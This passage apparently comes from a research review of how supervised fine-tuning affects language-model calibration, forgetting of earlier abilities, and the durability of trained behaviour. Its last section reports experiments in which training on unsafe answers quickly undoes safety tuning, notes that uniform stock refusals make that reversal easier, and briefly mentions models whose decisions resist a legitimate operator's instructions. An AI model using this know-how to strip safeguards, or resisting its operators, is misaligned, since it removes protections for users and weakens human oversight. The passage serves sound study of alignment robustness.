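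The study's main result is that fine-tuning worsened the ranking in 112 combinations and improved it in 104. This nearly even split is probably an artefact. Some of the twelve measures, such as average token probability, are high when a model is confident. Others, such as entropy, are high when it is unsure and must be reversed to serve as confidence scores, which the study apparently did not do. In all 18 pairings of model and task, PRR for entropy moved in the opposite direction to PRR for token probability, usually by almost the same amount. By token probability alone, fine-tuning improved the ranking in 13 of the 18 pairings, and four of the five declines were in maths.

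Even a corrected count wouldn't show how ECE changed. Suppose fine-tuning raised a model's confidence scores from between 0.5 and 0.7 to between 0.9 and 0.95, without changing its answers or their ranking by confidence. PRR would stay the same, but ECE would rise sharply if the model had been well calibrated before. Something like this may have happened, because average token probabilities rose over the epochs whether or not the answers improved.

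Few studies have measured ECE while varying the amount of training. In *Tracing the Scientific Discovery Capacity of LLMs to Their Training Data*, Uzunoglu, Revsine and colleagues (2026) report that repeated training increased calibration error in models trained to propose new materials or changes to DNA sequences. The effect of the number of different examples is less clear. *How many LLM-labelled rows does a decision encoder need* (2026) covers a model that classifies text rather than generating it. Its ECE was highest with 10% of the training data (9.6%) and lowest with 20% (4.1%), but the differences between dataset sizes were about as large as those between random seeds.

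The smallest instruction dataset can harm calibration the most. In *Calibrated Language Models and How to Find Them with Label Smoothing* (Huang, Lu and Zeng, 2025), Llama 3 8B had an MMLU ECE of 0.113 after SFT on Alpaca, compared with 0.050 and 0.038 after SFT on the larger Tulu and OpenHermes datasets. The datasets also differ in content, so this doesn't show that more data improves calibration, but it is evidence against the view that more examples must make it worse.

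### How confidence outruns accuracy

Ordinary SFT uses a "one-hot" target, which gives all the probability to the token in the example response. The loss therefore keeps falling long after that token has become the model's first choice.

Suppose a model is 70% confident on two-option questions and right 70% of the time. After a few epochs it answers every training question correctly, so further training can lower the loss only by making it more confident. Suppose also that the added training multiplies the log-odds of the model's preferred option by the same factor on training questions and new ones.

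| Log-odds | Confidence | Accuracy on new questions | Loss on training questions | Loss on new questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.70 | 70% | 0.36 | 0.61 |
| Doubled | 0.84 | 70% | 0.17 | 0.68 |
| Tripled | 0.93 | 70% | 0.08 | 0.84 |

Accuracy on new questions doesn't change, because the model still prefers the same options. A developer who watches only accuracy would therefore miss the harm, but watching the loss on new questions would lead them to stop early. The example also suggests why pretraining has less of this problem. When most of the text is new, unjustified certainty raises the loss. By this reasoning, 15 passes over 1,000 examples should harm calibration more than one pass over 15,000.

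In *Towards Objective Fine-tuning*, Wang, Shi and colleagues (2025) found that an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 assistant became overconfident when they fine-tuned it on science questions it could already answer. Its test accuracy levelled off at around 200 steps, but its confidence kept rising until it averaged over 85% for both right and wrong answers. When they trained it on questions it could not yet answer, accuracy and confidence rose together.

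This somewhat supports light fine-tuning, since stopping at about 200 steps would have kept most of the accuracy and avoided much of the overconfidence. But if SFT mainly brings out what a model has already learned, as the superficial alignment hypothesis holds, a good set of examples will consist largely of material that inflates confidence. Removing such examples doesn't reliably fix this. When Wang and colleagues deleted a quarter of them, calibration improved on one dataset and worsened on another.

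### Label smoothing

Label smoothing softens the one-hot target. For a vocabulary of K tokens and a given token y, the loss at each position is

L = −Σₖ [(1 − β)·1(k = y) + β/K] log pₖ

where 1(k = y) is 1 for the given token and 0 for the rest. With β = 0.1 and a large vocabulary, this loss is lowest when the given token has a probability of about 0.9, so training no longer rewards near-certainty.

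In the multilingual experiments, smoothing removed most of the ECE that SFT had added. Huang, Lu and Zeng also tested smoothing on nine pairings of model and dataset in English, and MMLU ECE fell in all nine. It fell from 0.096 to 0.028 for Mistral-7B trained on Tulu, and from 0.353 to 0.016 for Gemma 2 2B trained on OpenHermes. Accuracy changed by no more than 1.1 points.

Smoothing helped Llama models with 1 and 3 billion parameters much less. Huang, Lu and Zeng argue that a small model with a large vocabulary can't become very certain, which leaves little overconfidence to remove. Gemma 2 2B doesn't fit this explanation well, since it is small, has an even larger vocabulary and became the most overconfident. They point out that Gemma 2 caps the scores from which it computes probabilities, but by their formula, a cap should make certainty harder to reach.

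These tests score a model's choice among fixed options, so they could miss harm to longer answers. A model that matched the smoothed targets exactly would put nearly 10% of its probability at each position on tokens chosen whether or not they made sense. If it sampled from its full distribution, its chance of writing 200 tokens without one of these would be less than one in a billion. Real models don't fit the targets this closely, and a user can avoid the problem by always taking the most probable token. But Aphale and Liu's attempt to smooth a heavily trained coding model led to the worst reinforcement learning results in their study, which suggests that smoothing can harm longer answers in practice.

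A more selective version smooths only the examples that the model already predicts well. When Wang and colleagues used it on the same Llama assistant, ECE on the science questions was 2.5%, compared with 11.2% after ordinary SFT, and accuracy was slightly higher.

### Mixing the old and new weights

A developer can also repair calibration after training, by averaging the weights of the models before and after post-training:

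θ(λ) = (1 − λ)θ_base + λθ_tuned

Setting λ = 0 gives the base model, and λ = 1 gives the finished assistant. Hu and colleagues mainly interpolated along an arc between the two sets of weights, but straight averaging gave similar results. Interpolating the weights requires no further training.

For Llama 3.1 8B, a mixture with λ = 0.9 scored 51.0% on BBH, a set of reasoning tasks, versus 50.7% for the assistant, and ECE fell from 0.198 to 0.074. On GPQA, a test of graduate-level science, a mixture with λ = 0.7 scored 33.0%, versus 31.5% for the base model and 29.1% for the assistant, and ECE fell from 0.320 to 0.065. The accuracy gains may be partly luck, because Hu and colleagues highlight the best mixture for each test and GPQA has only a few hundred questions, but the falls in ECE are too large to explain that way.

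Mixing has drawbacks similar to those of training less. As the weights moved towards the base model, the Gemma models followed instructions less well, and toxicity increased. But the Llama result at λ = 0.9 suggests that a developer may undo much of the damage to calibration by reversing only a tenth of the change in weights.

### Lost knowledge or the wrong scale?

If a single number can correct a model's confidence, it is hard to argue that the model has lost knowledge. In the two-option example, dividing the tripled log-odds by three restores the original 70% exactly. This correction is called temperature scaling, and the number is fitted on held-out questions. It keeps the options in the same order, so it neither adds nor removes information about which is most likely.

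Researchers can check whether information has been lost by measuring how well confidence still separates right answers from wrong ones. A common measure is AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, where 0.5 is equivalent to guessing. Before Xie and colleagues repaired its calibration, Qwen3-4B had a poor ECE but an average AUROC of 0.806, so much of the information was still there.

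Other results do show a loss. In Wang and colleagues' experiment, AUROC at step 600 was 0.77 after training on questions the model could already answer and 0.85 after training on those it couldn't. Temperature scaling fitted on the science questions also did little for their fine-tuned assistant, lowering ECE from 11.2% to 9.9% on those questions and from 23.4% to 21.3% on psychology questions. In *The Alignment Paradox*, variation in meaning across repeated answers predicted errors fairly well for base models (0.78) but hardly better than chance for assistants (0.51), which often gave the same false answer every time.

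The success of weight mixing shows only that the base model had the information. It doesn't show whether the assistant kept it, because mixing brings back the base model's weights.

Calibration also isn't always worth keeping. Uzunoglu and colleagues build on a theorem by Kalai and Vempala about models that write factual statements unprompted. Under its assumptions, if 20% of the statements in the training data are facts that appear only once, a perfectly calibrated model must write falsehoods at least about 20% of the time. The theorem concerns calibration over everything a model might write, so it doesn't justify overconfidence in answers to questions. But a developer who wants fewer false statements may have reason to give up some of this calibration by moving away from the pretrained distribution.

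### Confidence in words

Most users never see token probabilities, only what an assistant writes about its certainty, which can be calibrated quite differently. Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense also showed their models each MMLU option in turn and asked whether it was right. They recorded the probability of the token "true", a percentage the model wrote, or a phrase such as "somewhat high". The table gives average ECE for the six pairs.

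| Source of confidence | Base model | Assistant, plain prompt | Assistant, chat template |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probability of each answer letter | 0.06 | 0.19 | 0.22 |
| Probability of "true" | 0.10 | 0.27 | 0.29 |
| Written percentage | 0.39 | 0.55 | 0.61 |
| Written phrase | 0.34 | 0.45 | 0.50 |

The written percentages have an ECE close to 0.75, which is what a model would get if it were 100% sure of every option, since three of the four options are wrong. *Self-Calibrating Language Models via Test-Time Discriminative Distillation* (2026) likewise reports that the probability of "true" is better calibrated than stated confidence. Some earlier work found the opposite for instruction-tuned models, so which is better calibrated may depend on the assistant and the wording of the request.

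The assistants were also more confident in an answer when it appeared in their own turn. Moving the same answer to the user's turn lowered the average probability of "true" by 15.8 points and its ECE by 9.8 points. This suggests that part of the overconfidence comes from how an assistant treats its own turns rather than from missing knowledge.

Base models were also poorly calibrated when they stated their confidence in writing, with an average ECE of at least 0.34. Light fine-tuning might preserve well-calibrated token probabilities, but a user who reads only the text would gain little from them unless the training examples also taught the assistant to express its uncertainty accurately.

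## How much capability does fine-tuning cost?

Fine-tuning runs that produce about the same gain on a new task can lower an assistant's scores on its older abilities by anywhere from a point or two to thirty points. The learning rate seems to affect the size of this drop at least as much as the number of examples or epochs. Instruction following and other free-form writing usually decline most, while multiple-choice scores fall much less, so some of the missing ability may still be in the model but harder to bring out. Nearly all the studies that vary the training start from models that were already assistants, so they are weaker evidence about turning a base model into an assistant.

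### From one epoch to eight

O'Neill and colleagues trained separate models for one, two, four and eight epochs on 5,000 examples from each of their four commercial datasets. They then ran IFEval, the test of instruction following. In the case they single out, full fine-tuning of Qwen3-8B on customer support, the score was 0.78 before training, 0.73 after two epochs and 0.34 after eight. (This "base" model had probably already been through some post-training.)

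Support was one of the worst cases. IFEval scores fell with more epochs in about half of the combinations of model, method and dataset, most steeply on data full of instructions. On the information-extraction datasets, the score was already low and stayed flat. The judge's score for the trained task held steady or rose through all eight epochs, so a developer who tested only that task would have seen no reason to stop. Training on one dataset also lowered the models' scores on the other three tasks, by 0.05 to 0.44 after the longest runs.

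In an example from O'Neill and colleagues, fine-tuning on the support data lowered the IFEval score by 0.05 in the first two epochs and by 0.39 in the next six. This doesn't fit their claim that most of the capability loss comes from doing any fine-tuning, and that extra epochs only add to it. The claim may still hold for the extraction datasets, if most of the loss there came in the first epoch or two.

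A follow-up with 10,000 and 15,000 examples gave similar results. IFEval scores fell between one and four epochs in 10 of 12 cases, by an average of 0.15, though each score rests on only 50 prompts. Fresh examples helped the models learn the task more than repeated passes did. Going from 10,000 to 15,000 examples lowered held-out loss by a further 5.9% on average, and the lowest loss nearly always came from 15,000 examples and two epochs. These comparisons measure loss on the new task, so they don't show that fresh examples do less harm to old abilities.

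Two smaller experiments suggest that the learning-rate schedule and the optimiser affect how much capability a model loses, as well as the number of training steps. The learning rate normally shrinks towards the end of a run. When O'Neill and colleagues held it constant for eight epochs on the support data, IFEval ended at 0.15 instead of 0.39, with almost the same held-out loss. They also replaced the usual optimiser, the rule that turns the loss into weight changes, with a newer one called Muon. After one epoch, task quality was about equal, but IFEval was 0.09 higher on average. Both results are tentative, because the first comes from a single run and the second from one model per dataset.

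### Similar gains with gentler settings

O'Neill and colleagues chose their learning rates by loss on the trained task, as developers usually do. Joshi, Srebro and Malach argue in *Tune for Retention, Not Just Gain* (2026) that choosing settings only by performance on the new task causes much of the forgetting that researchers blame on SFT.

They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, an assistant, for two epochs on one of three tasks: chemistry questions, tool use or questions from the US bar exam. For each task they tried seven learning rates and three batch sizes, with three random seeds. They also tested nine abilities the model already had, including coding, maths, general knowledge and refusing harmful requests. They picked the settings that maximised the gain on the new task plus the change in the average score on those nine abilities. The table shows the results of those settings on the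 test questions, with the first two columns in percentage points.

| New task | Gain on new task | Change in average of nine | IFEval (73.3 before) | MATH (72.3 before) | MMLU (71.8 before) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chemistry | +34.6 | −1.4 | 64.2 | 70.2 | 71.5 |
| Tool use | +28.5 | −2.8 | 65.8 | 69.4 | 71.5 |
| Bar exam | +23.3 | −9.9 | 50.4 | 52.9 | 71.6 |

For chemistry, choosing the settings by the new task alone would have gained another 2.2 points on that task and lost another 7.1 on the older abilities. The tool-use result may be slightly too high, because the test has only 97 questions and Joshi and colleagues used all of them both to choose the settings and to report the score.

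They also reran experiments that had made SFT look much worse than reinforcement learning, including some from *Retaining by Doing*. In one, Llama 3.1 8B Instruct learned to answer MMLU questions. With settings close to the original ones, SFT gained 9.3 points on MMLU and lost 33.0 on five other tests. With a fifth of the learning rate and smaller batches, it gained 12.1 and lost nothing. Reinforcement learning gained 12.0 and lost 1.2. Reinforcement learning still had an advantage on a 1-billion-parameter Llama, where it lost at most 0.3 points, compared with 2.7 and 3.9 for the gentler SFT runs, but the gap was far smaller than in the original comparison.

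Many small updates can do less damage to a model than fewer, larger ones. In a rerun of a tool-use experiment by Shenfeld, Damani and colleagues, one SFT run used a learning rate of 0.00005 and batches of 64, which gives about 130 updates over two epochs. Another used 0.00001 and batches of 16, which gives about 500. Summed over all updates, the second run's learning rate was about 80% of the first's. Yet the second run lost only 1.4 points on the older tests, compared with 10.7 for the first, and scored just one point lower on tool use.

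Results from Joshi and colleagues complicate the case for light fine-tuning. In their badly tuned runs, forgetting began early, so training for fewer epochs would not have prevented it. With a low learning rate, a third epoch of chemistry training brought a slight further gain and little extra forgetting. A developer who wants to protect old abilities should therefore probably lower the learning rate before reducing the amount of training data.

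That developer also has to test the old abilities directly, because in Joshi and colleagues' runs, neither the loss nor the distance the weights moved during training distinguished harmful runs from harmless ones. A few tests can be enough. Joshi and colleagues used the chemistry runs to pick three of the nine tests (MMLU, MATH and a test of refusals), and on the other two tasks those three led to the same choice of settings as all nine.

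Good settings didn't remove every trade-off. When Joshi and colleagues limited the average loss to 3 points, SFT could gain only 7.3 points on the bar exam, while self-distillation, the on-policy method that Shenfeld, Damani and colleagues proposed, gained 18.5.

At two epochs, the two teams' results differ less than their conclusions. O'Neill and colleagues saw IFEval fall by 5 points after training on the support data. Joshi and colleagues saw it fall by 7 to 9 points after training on chemistry and tool use, even with settings chosen to protect it. The teams score the test differently, so the sizes aren't directly comparable. The "little to no forgetting" that Joshi and colleagues report is an average, kept small by multiple-choice tests whose scores hardly change. Both teams found that performance on the new task doesn't reveal the damage. Neither study shows whether eight epochs at a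 low learning rate, chosen to protect old abilities, would have avoided the fall to 0.34.

### Counting the answers that flip

Gains on some questions can hide forgetting on others when scores are averaged, so Harmon and colleagues compared models question by question in *Mapping Post-Training Forgetting in Language Models at Scale*. For nearly 30 combinations of model and training, mostly released models, they ran both the trained model and its starting checkpoint on 12 multiple-choice benchmarks. They count forgotten answers and newly correct ones as shares of all the questions.

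Guessing complicates the count. A model that doesn't know the answer to a four-option question will be right a quarter of the time if it guesses at random, so some answers flip by luck. Harmon and colleagues assume that a model either knows an answer or guesses like this. With accuracy a and k options, the share of questions it gets right by luck is (1 − a)/(k − 1). They multiply this share by the error rate after training and subtract the result:

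F_true = F − [(1 − a_before)/(k − 1)] · (1 − a_after)

F is the raw share of answers that flipped from right to wrong. Suppose accuracy on a four-option test falls from 80% to 70% and no wrong answer becomes right, so F is 10%. Before training, 0.20/3, or about 6.7%, of the answers were lucky guesses. After training, 30% of the answers are wrong. The correction is 0.067 × 0.30, or about 2 points, which lowers the 10% to about 8%. Harmon and colleagues report about 6%, which doesn't follow from their formula.

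The correction is probably too small. It assumes that after training, the model is no more likely to miss a question it had guessed correctly than any other question. In fact, the questions it had guessed are the ones it is least likely to know. If a model knows 60% of the answers and guesses the rest at random from four options, both before and after training, its accuracy stays at 70% and it has forgotten nothing. But 0.4 × 0.25 × 0.75 = 7.5% of its answers change from right to wrong. The correction removes only 3 percentage points, leaving 4.5% as apparent forgetting. Real models seem to guess more consistently before and after training. Intellect-2, a 32-billion-parameter model that barely differs from its starting model, had a corrected forgetting rate of only 1.3%. Still, small differences between models in the next table may be noise.

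| Model after training | Starting model | Forgotten, all subjects | Gained, all subjects | Forgotten, maths | Gained, maths |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | Base | 8.2% | 11.0% | 4.2% | 19.0% |
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | Base | 10.8% | 11.4% | 7.3% | 19.3% |
| QwQ-32B | Base | 5.4% | 10.3% | 1.5% | 22.5% |
| s1.1 7B | Assistant | 7.7% | 9.1% | 6.6% | 11.5% |
| OpenThinker3 7B | Assistant | 8.4% | 9.7% | 4.1% | 14.7% |
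| Nemotron Code Reasoning 7B | Assistant | 17.7% | 6.7% | 16.6% | 10.4% |
| s1.1 32B | Assistant | 3.9% | 6.2% | 3.2% | 9.4% |
| OpenThinker2 32B | Assistant | 2.9% | 5.3% | 1.0% | 10.1% |

The first three rows cover developers' full post-training of a base model. They support Harmon and colleagues' main finding of low to moderate forgetting alongside large gains in maths. Results were worse on factual and cultural questions. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct forgot 15.0% of the answers in a group of general-knowledge tests and gained 7.5%. Llama forgot 25.3% in the "culture" group, but that group contains only two tasks, one about sport and one about recommending films.

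The three 7B models in the lower rows all start from Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, so comparing them helps show how the amount of training data affects forgetting. The s1.1 model was trained on a small set of reasoning examples and OpenThinker3 on a large, mixed one, but they forgot about the same share of answers. The Nemotron model, trained on a large amount of code, forgot more than twice as much. At 32 billion parameters, the heavily trained OpenThinker2 forgot no more than the lightly trained s1.1. More data therefore didn't reliably mean more forgetting, and a broad mixture seems to have helped. However, these models also differ in their learning rates and in who wrote their training answers, and Harmon and colleagues found no single factor that explained the results with large datasets.

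### Lost or harder to bring out?

A model that answers incorrectly after training may still have the knowledge. Harmon and colleagues saw this with the Qwen2.5-Coder models, which Alibaba made by pretraining Qwen2.5 base models further on code. When asked questions in the usual chat format, these models seemed to have forgotten a great deal. One might answer a question about a US president and then add code, which made the answer hard for the scoring program to extract. When the prompt contained worked examples of the expected format, the models seemed to have forgotten much less. Similarly, the Nemotron model sometimes gave a number when the test required the letter beside it.

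The same problem affects the gains. A base model often needs a careful prompt to bring out its knowledge, so an assistant can score higher without having more of it. Harmon and colleagues believe that much of the improvement after instruction tuning comes from better access to existing knowledge, even though they gave the base models examples of the format.

Joshi and colleagues' experiments also suggest that some knowledge survives fine-tuning. At the highest learning rate, average scores fell by about 20 to 49 points on the free-form tests but only 3 to 8 on the multiple-choice tests. Even with the chosen settings, training on the bar exam lowered the MATH score by 19 points and left MMLU almost unchanged. But the free-form and multiple-choice tests measure different abilities. Solving a maths problem takes many correct steps, and the model might really have become worse at that. Joshi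 and colleagues leave the question open and suggest testing the same abilities in both formats, which would be a much better comparison.

Forgetting can also be measured from the model's probabilities instead of its written answers. In *When Can First-Order Models of Fine-Tuning Bound Forgetting?*, Su and Zhang (2026) track the log-probability of a fact's correct answer minus that of the most likely of three wrong answers. They count a fact as forgotten when this margin drops below zero. Fine-tuning with LoRA on other facts pushed some margins below zero, so bad formatting can't explain all forgetting. Even this measure uses only one wording of each question, though, and the model might still recall the fact if the question were worded differently.

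The clearest case of real loss comes from very small models. In *Forgetting in Language Models*, Marek, Cho and colleagues (2026) pretrained models with 6 million parameters on English text, then fine-tuned them on Spanish. With a KL penalty, a model pretrained on 20 tokens per parameter could learn Spanish without getting worse at English. A model pretrained on 17,000 tokens per parameter could not, no matter how they set the penalty. Models of the same size that learned both languages from the start couldn't do well at both either, so the problem was a lack of capacity. Marek and colleagues note that developers have trained some small models on up to 60,000 tokens per parameter, but did not test whether larger models run out of capacity in the same way.

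An ability that needs a special prompt is of no use to someone who asks an ordinary question, whether fine-tuning hid it or removed it. The difference matters more to a developer, who could restore a hidden ability, but not a lost one, with a better prompt or a little training on formats.

### LoRA, KL penalties and replay

*LoRA Learns Less and Forgets Less* found that LoRA reduced forgetting, but O'Neill and colleagues later found that it eroded instruction following about as much as full fine-tuning did. In another later study, Marek and colleagues fine-tuned a 205-million-parameter base model on mathematical text and found that LoRA learned less and forgot more than full fine-tuning.

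Riemer, Miehling and colleagues (2025), in *The Effectiveness of Approximate Regularized Replay for Efficient Supervised Fine-Tuning*, found severe forgetting with LoRA even on tiny datasets. They trained Qwen2.5 assistants with between 1.5 and 14 billion parameters on 1,000 examples of a single task, such as writing headlines or simplifying a text. The adapters had fewer than 0.5% as many parameters as the model. On average, the models lost 15.4 points across six tests of abilities they had before fine-tuning. The 14-billion-parameter model lost 20.9 points and scored slightly below the 1.5-billion-parameter model that had not been fine-tuned. As with Deletion Tuning, the number of trained weights poorly predicted how much the model's behaviour would change.

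They then tried two remedies. The first was a penalty on KL divergence from the starting model, which should help if forgetting increases with that divergence, as Shenfeld and colleagues argue. The second was replay, which mixes older material into the new training data. Since Alibaba hasn't published Qwen's pretraining data, Riemer and colleagues used ordinary web text instead, adding one passage for each training example. The table gives averages over the four model sizes and five tasks. The gain on the new task is measured in BERTScore points, which compare the meaning of an answer with that of a reference.

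| Added to LoRA | Points lost on older tests | Points gained on new task |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 15.4 | 2.5 |
| Replay | 5.4 | 2.4 |
| KL penalty, weight 0.001 | 8.4 | 2.7 |
| KL penalty, weight 0.01 | 1.2 | 1.8 |
| KL penalty, weight 0.1 | 0.0 | 0.7 |
| Replay and KL penalty, weight 0.001 | 2.8 | 2.6 |
| Replay and KL penalty, weight 0.01 | −0.1 | 1.5 |

Replay removed about two thirds of the forgetting while barely reducing performance on the new task. A strong KL penalty removed all the forgetting but also most of the learning. The best compromise was probably replay with a weak penalty, which kept the whole gain and cut the forgetting by more than 80%. Replay at this rate doubles the computation. The penalty adds little overhead to LoRA, because the starting model is already in memory and running it forward again takes little computation compared with full fine-tuning.

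Riemer and colleagues used the same learning rate throughout, based on trial runs with the 3-billion-parameter model, and never let it decay. Joshi and colleagues' findings suggest that a lower or decaying rate might have prevented some of the forgetting without any remedy. The fixed rate may also explain why larger models forgot more in Riemer and colleagues' experiments, whereas they usually forgot less in Harmon and colleagues' comparisons.

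A model needs more steps to learn the same amount at a low learning rate. In Marek and colleagues' small models, once the rate was low, lowering it further increased the number of steps roughly in inverse proportion, with little further benefit. Replay let the models train quickly at a high rate without much forgetting.

They also found a way to do replay without outside data, by having the starting model write the replay text. In their one test on a larger model, they taught Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct to write Verilog, a language for designing computer chips, using about 200,000 examples. Although this model had already been tuned as an assistant, it produced passages that looked like pretraining data when given only the marker that opens a text. A KL penalty measured on those passages almost eliminated forgetting on three tests of science and general knowledge. A penalty measured on text from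 Olmo 3's pretraining data worked equally well.

Ordinary next-token training on the Olmo text, by contrast, caused more forgetting than no replay. Marek and colleagues suggest that the model then had to learn a second new distribution, while the KL penalty only required it to keep its old predictions. The result conflicts with that of Riemer and colleagues, who succeeded with ordinary training on web text but found self-generated text too uniform to help much. The two teams used different models, tasks and ways of generating text, so it isn't clear which difference matters. A developer who has the compute to run the starting model alongside the new one would probably gain most from a KL penalty on varied, pretraining-like text.

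### Merging with the starting model

Averaging the weights of the starting and tuned models improved calibration in Hu and colleagues' experiments, but Harmon and colleagues had less success using it to reduce forgetting. They averaged each of three tuned models with its starting checkpoint, giving the checkpoint either a large or a small weight.

Only the mixture of OpenThinker-7B and the Qwen2.5 assistant improved slightly overall, and it still forgot a moderate share of answers. Four mixtures of Qwen2.5-Coder-7B and its base model had corrected forgetting rates of 6.1% to 13.9% relative to one of the two originals. The mixture of OpenThinker3-7B and the Qwen2.5 assistant failed badly, often repeating words without reaching an answer.

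Harmon and colleagues suspect that the weights of the models in each pair had moved too far apart for averaging to work, and note that successful merges in other studies often combine eight or more models. They also cite earlier work on reinforcement learning from human feedback in which averaging was the best of the remedies tried. If distance between the weights is the problem, merging should work better after light fine-tuning than after heavy. A developer could check this by merging the starting model with each of several checkpoints from one SFT run.

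## Does more fine-tuning hold behaviour in place better?

More supervised fine-tuning of the same kind doesn't reliably make a trained behaviour harder to remove. In some experiments, models trained on more safe answers became unsafe faster when later trained on unsafe ones. In others, the length of the initial training made no clear difference. Varying the examples helped, and so did teaching the behaviour during pretraining, although enough retraining could still remove it.

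### Alignment data as the smaller dataset

*Language Models Resist Alignment* (Ji, Wang and colleagues, 2024) calls the pull of the pretrained distribution on a model "elasticity". This includes resistance, which means that a base model is hard to move away from that distribution, and rebound, which means that a tuned model returns towards it quickly when later training opposes the tuning.

Their explanation treats training as compression. Since a model needs few bits to encode text it expects, one trained on several datasets is in effect a single code for all of them. To keep the total length short, the code has to favour the datasets with the most text. Take a large pretraining dataset D₁ and a small alignment dataset D₂, and add a little unrelated text. Ji and colleagues derive that the fit to each dataset changes roughly in inverse proportion to its size:

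(change in fit to D₂) / (change in fit to D₁) ≈ c · |D₁| / |D₂|

Suppose the pretraining data D₁ holds a trillion tokens, the alignment data D₂ holds ten million, and the constant c is about 1. The ratio of D₁ to D₂ is then 100,000, so if the new text changes the model's loss on the pretraining data by a millionth of a nat per token, it changes the loss on the alignment data by about a tenth of a nat. With ten times as much alignment data, the change would be about a hundredth of a nat, so by this rule alone, heavier fine-tuning should hold behaviour in place better.

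The proof assumes that the probabilities of possible responses follow a Pareto distribution, in which a few responses are far more common than the rest. It also assumes that this distribution has the same parameters in every dataset and that the datasets are independent. Ji and colleagues name the choice of distribution as the main limitation of their theory.

A bigger problem is that the theory pools the datasets and ignores their order. Suppose a response has a probability of 10% in a trillion tokens of pretraining text and 100% in ten million tokens of alignment text. Pooling the two gives it a probability of 10.0009%. In practice, fine-tuning comes after pretraining and can bring the probability close to 100%, so the theorem describes a model that alignment has hardly changed.

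The direction of the change is also doubtful. Ji and colleagues define the quantity in their theorem so that a higher value means a better fit, but they interpret its increase as a worse fit. In their pooled model, adding a small amount of unrelated text slightly improves the fit to the alignment data because it makes the overall distribution more even. The case for elasticity therefore depends on the experiments.

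### Going back and going forward

To test resistance, Ji and colleagues fine-tuned two Llama 2 models and Llama 3 8B for one epoch on each of three datasets, saving a checkpoint after each third of the data. Each checkpoint then answered new prompts. In all 27 comparisons, training a later checkpoint on an earlier one's answers gave a lower loss than training the earlier one on the later one's answers. For Llama-2-7B on the Alpaca data, training the second checkpoint on the first one's answers gave a loss of 0.159, and the reverse gave 0.202. Some gaps were tiny, such as 0.1719 against 0.1721.

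Ji and colleagues conclude that returning to earlier behaviour is easier than leaving it. But they measured loss on different texts for the two directions, and loss depends on how predictable the text is as well as on how far apart the two models are. The earlier checkpoints' answers may simply have been easier to predict.

The rebound experiments are more persuasive. Ji and colleagues trained Gemma-2B and Llama-2-7B on 1,000, 2,000, 5,000 or 10,000 examples of a desired behaviour, either positive film reviews or safe answers, and then on 100 to 2,000 examples of the opposite. Models that had seen more of the desired behaviour started out better, declined faster and ended up worse. The decline slowed after the initial drop, which the researchers attribute to resistance as the models approached their pretrained behaviour.

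The initial drop was also faster in larger Qwen models, across sizes of 0.5, 4 and 7 billion parameters, and in TinyLlama checkpoints with more pretraining, from 0.1 to 3 trillion tokens. A 72-billion-parameter Qwen model also rebounded. On film reviews, the pattern held when the team used DPO for the opposing training, and when they taught negative reviews before positive ones.

Starting higher gave the most heavily trained models further to fall, but it doesn't explain why they ended up lowest. Elasticity might explain this, or the first training may also have taught the models the format of the task, so that each opposing example in the same format had more effect. A developer could separate these explanations by first training a model on a balanced mix of positive and negative reviews.

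If the result holds generally, it gives little support to either light or heavier fine-tuning as a way to hold behaviour in place. A lightly tuned model loses its trained behaviour more slowly mainly because it has less to lose. Increasing the training set from 1,000 examples to 10,000 improves behaviour but does not protect it against later training on the opposite. However, commercial post-training can use millions of varied examples, and few developers deliberately train a model to do the reverse of what it has just learned.

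### Longer training and more varied examples

Huang, Chen and Dong (2026), in *Alignment Dynamics in LLM Fine-Tuning*, repeated the rebound test while varying the number of steps in the first training. They gave base models a short round of ordinary instruction tuning, trained them on safe answers and then trained them on unsafe ones. Safety fell quickly to its original level however long the models had trained on safe answers. Longer training gave no protection, but it also did no obvious harm, which makes this result milder than Ji and colleagues'. Models trained to misbehave likewise went back to normal after a few steps on harmless answers.

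Their theory links the speed of the return to how narrow the trained behaviour is. In the simplest case, at a single token position, the force that pulls the model back is

F = −s Σ aᵢ² + (1 − s) Σ bᵢ²

Here s is the probability that the answer will be safe, the aᵢ are the probabilities of each next token among safe answers, and the bᵢ are those among unsafe ones. A negative F lowers the chance of a safe answer. Suppose s is 0.9 and the unsafe answers are spread evenly over ten opening words. Then F is −0.89 if every safe answer opens with the same word, but only −0.08 if the safe answers are also spread evenly over ten words. On this account, a stock refusal such as "I cannot" makes safety training unusually easy to reverse.

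To test this, Huang and colleagues built four sets of safe answers, ranging from a single fixed refusal to answers in many styles. Models trained on the less varied sets lost their safety faster during later training, even when they started out equally safe and even when the later training used ordinary Alpaca examples. The experiment doesn't measure the forces directly, and the theory covers only limited amounts of SFT. Still, the result gives developers a practical reason to make their safe answers more varied before adding more of them.

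Huang and colleagues used opposing training to bring each model back to its original score, then repeated the first training. Models whose first training had been longer relearned the behaviour faster, which would not happen if the opposing training had simply returned them to the pretrained distribution. So more SFT can make a behaviour easier to restore without making it harder to remove. This includes bad behaviour, which may return after a few steps of further training even once it has been removed.

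### Ordinary training after alignment

Most developers who fine-tune an assistant want to teach it a task without changing its other behaviour, but the amount of training can still affect that behaviour. *When Safety Becomes An Outlier* (2026) starts from a model tuned on 1,000 harmful requests with safe answers and 9,000 harmless examples, then trains it further on 1,000 to 10,000 harmless Alpaca examples. The model's harmfulness stayed fairly stable after the smallest amount of further training, rose fastest in the middle of the range and then levelled off.

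Fine-tuning usually damages only some behaviours. *How LLM Task-Adaptation Reshapes Alignment* (2026) compares models before and after SFT on a task, across 60 combinations of model and alignment measure. Eighteen shifted, 32 stayed equivalent to within five percentage points, and the other ten were unclear. Reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers moved the measures by only 1.5 points on average. Some behaviours can also be too firmly fixed. *Alignment Inertia* (2026) finds that particular decisions are hard for a legitimate operator to change through instructions, and that fine-tuning with LoRA sometimes makes them harder to change.

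The choice of examples can matter as much as their number. In *Continual Safety Alignment via Gradient-Based Sample Selection*, Bach, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) trained Llama 3.1 8B Instruct for three epochs on 3,000 harmless examples, selected in different ways. Before this training, 3.2% of attacks on the model succeeded. Training on the examples with the largest gradients, which change the weights most, raised the success rate to 15.1%, while training on examples with moderate gradients raised it only to 4.9%. The examples with the largest gradients were mainly tasks with very short answers, unlike the longer answers the model usually gives.

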